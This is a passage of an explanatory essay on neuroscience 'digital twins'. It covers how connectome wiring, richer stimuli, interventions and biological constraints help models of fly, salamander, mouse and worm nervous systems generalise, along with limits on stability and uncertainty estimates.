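W_ij is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, φ is a fixed curve, and τ sets how quickly activity changes. The gain g_j determines how strongly neuron j responds to its input, and the bias b_j determines how active it is without input. A network of 1,000 neurons has 2,000 gains and biases and up to a million connection strengths, so giving the student the connections removes up to 99.8 per cent of the numbers it has to learn.

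The remaining unknowns matter because one wiring diagram can produce several different patterns of activity, as *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical* notes. Recordings from a small subset of neurons can identify the correct one. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that the number of neurons needed depends on the dimensionality of the activity, roughly the number of independent patterns it combines, and not on the size of the network. If three patterns account for all the activity, a network of 10,000 neurons needs about as many recordings as one of 1,000. Student networks that weren't given the connections failed to predict the activity of unrecorded neurons. Researchers can also use the theory to estimate which neurons to record next to improve the predictions most.

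Two of the teachers used real connectomes, one from a movement circuit in fruit fly larvae and one from the circuit that tracks an adult fly's heading. But the teacher and the student followed the same equations, whereas a brain also uses signals that wiring diagrams don't show. The study also tested whether a model can predict the activity of unrecorded neurons, which is different from predicting responses to an unfamiliar stimulus.

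In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues came closer to testing unfamiliar stimuli. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion, with about 1.5 million connections taken from connectome data. They assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties, which left only 734 numbers to fit. They fitted these by training 50 versions of the model to estimate motion in video clips, because the real circuit does a similar job. They used no recordings of neural activity in the fitting.

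They then showed the model flashes and moving edges, and compared its responses with measurements from 26 earlier studies. For 32 cell types, researchers already knew whether the cell responds more to light or to darkness. The median prediction was right for all 32, and the version best at estimating motion was right for 30, compared with about 16 expected from guessing. The model also correctly predicted that the T4 and T5 cells detect motion and that their input cells do not respond selectively to it.

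This is good evidence of generalisation, since training used neither the flashes nor any neural recordings. However, predicting a preference for light or darkness is a much coarser test than predicting the size of a response, and all the tests concerned a circuit whose main job the researchers already knew.

Lappalainen and colleagues tested a model that kept the wiring, including which connections excite and which inhibit, but had its other parameters set at random. The model still predicted preferences for light or darkness well, but not the more complex preferences for directions of motion. Training on the motion task without detailed wiring also gave poor predictions.

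The wiring probably helped so much because each fly neuron connects to relatively few others. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this idea on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. When 10 per cent of the possible connections existed, a model given the connections but not their strengths predicted the neurons' responses with a typical correlation of 0.85. At 80 per cent, the correlation was 0.38. Adding rough estimates of the strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density.

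### What makes training data rich

Mineault and colleagues recommend "higher entropy", or less predictable, data, but the most unpredictable stimulus isn't necessarily the most useful. White noise, in which every square on a screen is black or white at random, has the highest possible entropy for a black and white display. Yet the chance that a patch of 10 by 10 squares is entirely white is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰, whereas a clear sky often fills such a patch. A recording made with white noise therefore contains no examples of how a neuron responds to a large bright area.

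McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes*, recorded from the cells that carry signals out of the retina in tiger salamanders. They showed the retinas white noise and natural images that jittered to mimic eye movements. They then trained three kinds of model on the responses to white noise and tested them on the responses to natural images.

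A deep network with about 150,000 parameters generalised better than two simpler models with about 4,000 each, even though having more parameters can make a model overfit, or learn accidental details of its training data. On familiar kinds of stimulus, it predicted new responses better after training on 25 minutes of recordings than the simplest model did after 60. McIntosh and colleagues suspect that the network's layered structure, which applies the same filters across the whole image, constrains it. If so, parameter count is a poor guide to how constrained a model is.

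One of the simpler models did particularly badly because its final step was an exponential function, so a change in average brightness could make its predicted firing rates absurdly high. Adding 5 to the input of an exponential multiplies the output by about 148, which would turn a prediction of 10 spikes per second into nearly 1,500. A check for impossible firing rates would catch that error, but it would miss a wrong prediction of 20 spikes per second because that rate is plausible.

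These results mainly compare types of model, but the networks trained on natural scenes developed more varied internal features than those trained on noise, which suggests that natural scenes reveal more about the retina. A direct test of whether richer data improve generalisation would train one copy of a network on noise and another on natural scenes for equal times, then compare the two on a third stimulus, such as moving bars. Wang and colleagues' mouse twin succeeded on artificial stimuli after training on natural video, which also fits the claim, but their experiment compared ways of training a core rather than sets of stimuli.

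Biological detail may partly make up for narrow training data. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (Ito, Haufler and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex, trained only on brief responses to moving stripes. The paper reports that the model generalised to new contrasts and to natural scenes. The model combines connectome data with measurements of synapses and of individual cell types, so the result doesn't show which mattered most.

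### Why more passive data may not help

Suppose an unrecorded neuron C drives both A and B, as in the earlier example of a twin that mistook correlation for cause. This time A also affects B, so that A = C and B = 0.5A + C. In passive recordings, B always equals 1.5A, so a model will predict that raising A by 1 raises B by 1.5, when it would actually raise B by 0.5. Longer recordings would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 0.5.

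An experimenter can solve this by stimulating A at random. If L is the strength of the stimulation, then A = C + L, and because L is unrelated to C,

Cov(L, B) / Cov(L, A) = 0.5,

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. The experimenter doesn't need to record C or even know that it exists. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* describes an approach for the fly brain with the same advantage, in that its estimates approach the true effects as data accumulate, despite unrecorded causes.

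Biological constraints can partly substitute for such experiments. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues simulated two circuits, each with two areas, A and B. Signals travelled only from A to B in one circuit, and in both directions in the other. The researchers adjusted the circuits until their normal activity was almost identical. They then fitted a generic network and a network with constraints based on cortical anatomy to that activity.

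On normal trials from the one-way circuit, the generic network matched the activity slightly better than the constrained network, with an error of 0.16 compared with 0.19. When the researchers stimulated or silenced area B, the generic network's error rose to 1.15, while the constrained network's rose only to 0.25. The generic network predicted that silencing B would make area A respond on every trial. In the simulated circuit, A still responded on about half of the trials.

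The researchers repeated the test with recordings from mice that had learned to lick for water after a touch on a whisker. The experimenters had silenced one brain area at a time using optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. The generic network's predictions of how this would change lick frequency were off by 21 percentage points on average, and the constrained network's by 16. The generic network again fitted normal trials better, so choosing a model by that fit would have meant choosing the one that was worse at predicting the effects of interventions.

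Two constraints accounted for most of the improvement: each neuron could only excite or only inhibit its targets, and inhibitory neurons could connect only within their own area. Simulating individual spikes or reducing the connections between areas made no significant difference. Sourmpis and colleagues explain that the light silences an area by activating its inhibitory neurons, so a network that connects those neurons wrongly goes wrong immediately. A constraint is therefore most useful when it applies to the part of the system that the new condition changes.

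### Stimulating every neuron in a worm

Researchers can do far more interventions in *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. They can identify each neuron in different worms, which lets them combine experiments on many animals. Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, propose stimulating the neurons singly and in pairs while recording all the others. They would then work out how each neuron's output depends on its inputs and combine these relationships into a "causally correct 'digital twin'". To test it, they would simulate perhaps 1,000 slightly different worms and check whether the group responds to any stimulation as a group of real worms would.

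They estimate that one microscope could process about 50,000 worms a year, which they consider enough to measure the effects of all roughly 90,000 ordered pairs of neurons. To keep the experiments simple, each neuron would have a 1 in 150 chance of carrying a light-sensitive protein, so a flash of light would activate about two random neurons per worm on average.

By a rough calculation, any two neurons would both carry the protein in about 2.2 of the 50,000 worms on average, and about one pair in nine would never occur. Some of these worms would also have a third active neuron, which complicates the measurement. Using several microscopes could fill these gaps. Even this plan does not remove the coverage problem, because there are also about 4.5 million combinations of three neurons, and the twin would have to generalise from pairs to larger groups.

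Haspel and colleagues would paralyse the worms during these experiments, then use existing recordings of freely moving worms to test and refine the model. The recordings would be a demanding test of the model under unfamiliar conditions, because a moving worm constantly changes its own sensory input. Their plan leaves out learning, which takes too long to study at this scale.

*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, published in 2023 by Andrew Leifer's group at Princeton, covers 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. It records how strongly and how quickly one neuron responds when researchers stimulate the other. The results differed from predictions based on anatomy. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, neurons often responded to others they weren't directly connected to, probably because of neuropeptides, chemical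 signals that travel outside synapses. These responses were weaker in mutant worms that couldn't release them.

The wiring was more useful when combined with the stimulation data. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a model that allows only connections that exist in the connectome. The researchers trained it on part of the stimulation data and tested it on the rest. It captured many responses between neurons with no direct connection, through chains of intermediate neurons, whereas models with scrambled wiring or none did poorly, as The Transmitter reports. This agrees with Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory that a connectome and some recordings together can achieve what neither can alone. The result supports the roadmap's claim for new measurements of the same kind, but not yet for worms in unfamiliar surroundings.

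Researchers are not yet close to building a causally correct twin of the whole worm. The essay *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* says that the existing datasets are too small for such a model, and that the wiring, gene activity and neural recordings come from different worms. Extending the method to mammals would be much harder. A mouse has about 70 million neurons and so about 2.5 quadrillion pairs of neurons, so researchers would have to select a tiny fraction of the possible experiments.

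### What a theory of stability would have to cover

More constraints might also keep a simulation accurate for longer, but proving this would take the precise theory of stability that Mineault and colleagues found lacking. A simple inequality shows what such a theory could provide. Let e_t be a twin's error after t steps, ε the largest new error it can make in one step, and q the factor by which an existing error grows or shrinks:

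e_(t+1) ≤ q e_t + ε.

If q is below 1 and the twin starts without error, its error never exceeds ε/(1 − q). For example, if each step adds at most 0.1 millimetres of new error and q = 0.9, a simulated paw stays within 1 millimetre of the real one however long the simulation runs. If q is above 1, the inequality gives no fixed limit on the error.

ε and q have to hold in every state the twin enters, even those nobody recorded. Researchers can calculate stability exactly for some models. The worm model fitted to the stimulation data is linear, so apart from random noise, each new state is a matrix multiplied by the previous state. Disturbances in such a model die out if all the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain patterns of activity, are smaller than 1 in size. But this result applies only to the model. If the worm's nervous system is close to chaos,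 a model that always settles down is wrong about the worm, even though it is stable.

Wiring might still help limit how far errors spread. The fly effectome study derived neural dynamics from the connectome and found that small, independent groups of neurons describe them best, and that stimulating one group has little effect on the others. If the real brain works like this, an error in one group would mostly stay there. According to the study, researchers still need to stimulate real neurons to find out how well signals travel across the whole brain.

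Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory estimates whether the available recordings are enough to determine a network's activity, but not how long a simulation will continue to resemble an animal whose brain works somewhat differently from the model.

### Better predictions without better warnings

A constraint can make a twin accurate in a wider range of conditions without showing where that range ends. In the mouse experiment, the constrained network made smaller errors than the generic one, but researchers couldn't tell from the constraints which of its predictions were inaccurate.

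Lappalainen and colleagues treat agreement between their 50 versions of the fly model as a measure of confidence, so disagreement serves as a warning. For one motion detector, T4c, the versions fell into three groups. One group correctly predicted that the cell responds to upward motion, another predicted downward motion, and the third predicted no preference. The average errors of the first two groups on the training task differed by less than half a per cent, so the task gave little reason to choose between them. A researcher who saw this disagreement would know to measure T4c. The versions that matched the measurement would also have the correct light or dark preferences for Mi4 and Mi9, two of the cells that supply T4c's input.

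However, all 50 versions share the same wiring and leave out the same things, such as electrical synapses and chemicals that change how neurons respond. If one of these matters for a new stimulus, the versions may agree on a wrong answer. Adding constraints can also make disagreement between versions a less reliable warning of error. Suppose the true response is 5 and the versions of a loosely constrained model predict anything from 2 to 10. A new constraint that is slightly wrong might narrow the predictions to between 7 and 7.5. The average error could well be smaller, but the close agreement would wrongly suggest that the predictions are accurate.

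Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, suggest that copying the causes of behaviour could itself enable a model to report when it lacks an answer. They contrast a language model trained on someone's diary with an emulation, which reproduces the brain's internal causes as well as its outputs. If asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, the language model would probably invent a plausible memory, while a true emulation would retrieve the real one or report that it had none.

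This would be graceful failure, but an exact emulation would also copy the person's mistakes, including false memories that the person reports with full confidence. An inexact emulation could also lose or distort memories, and the emulated person might have no way to notice.
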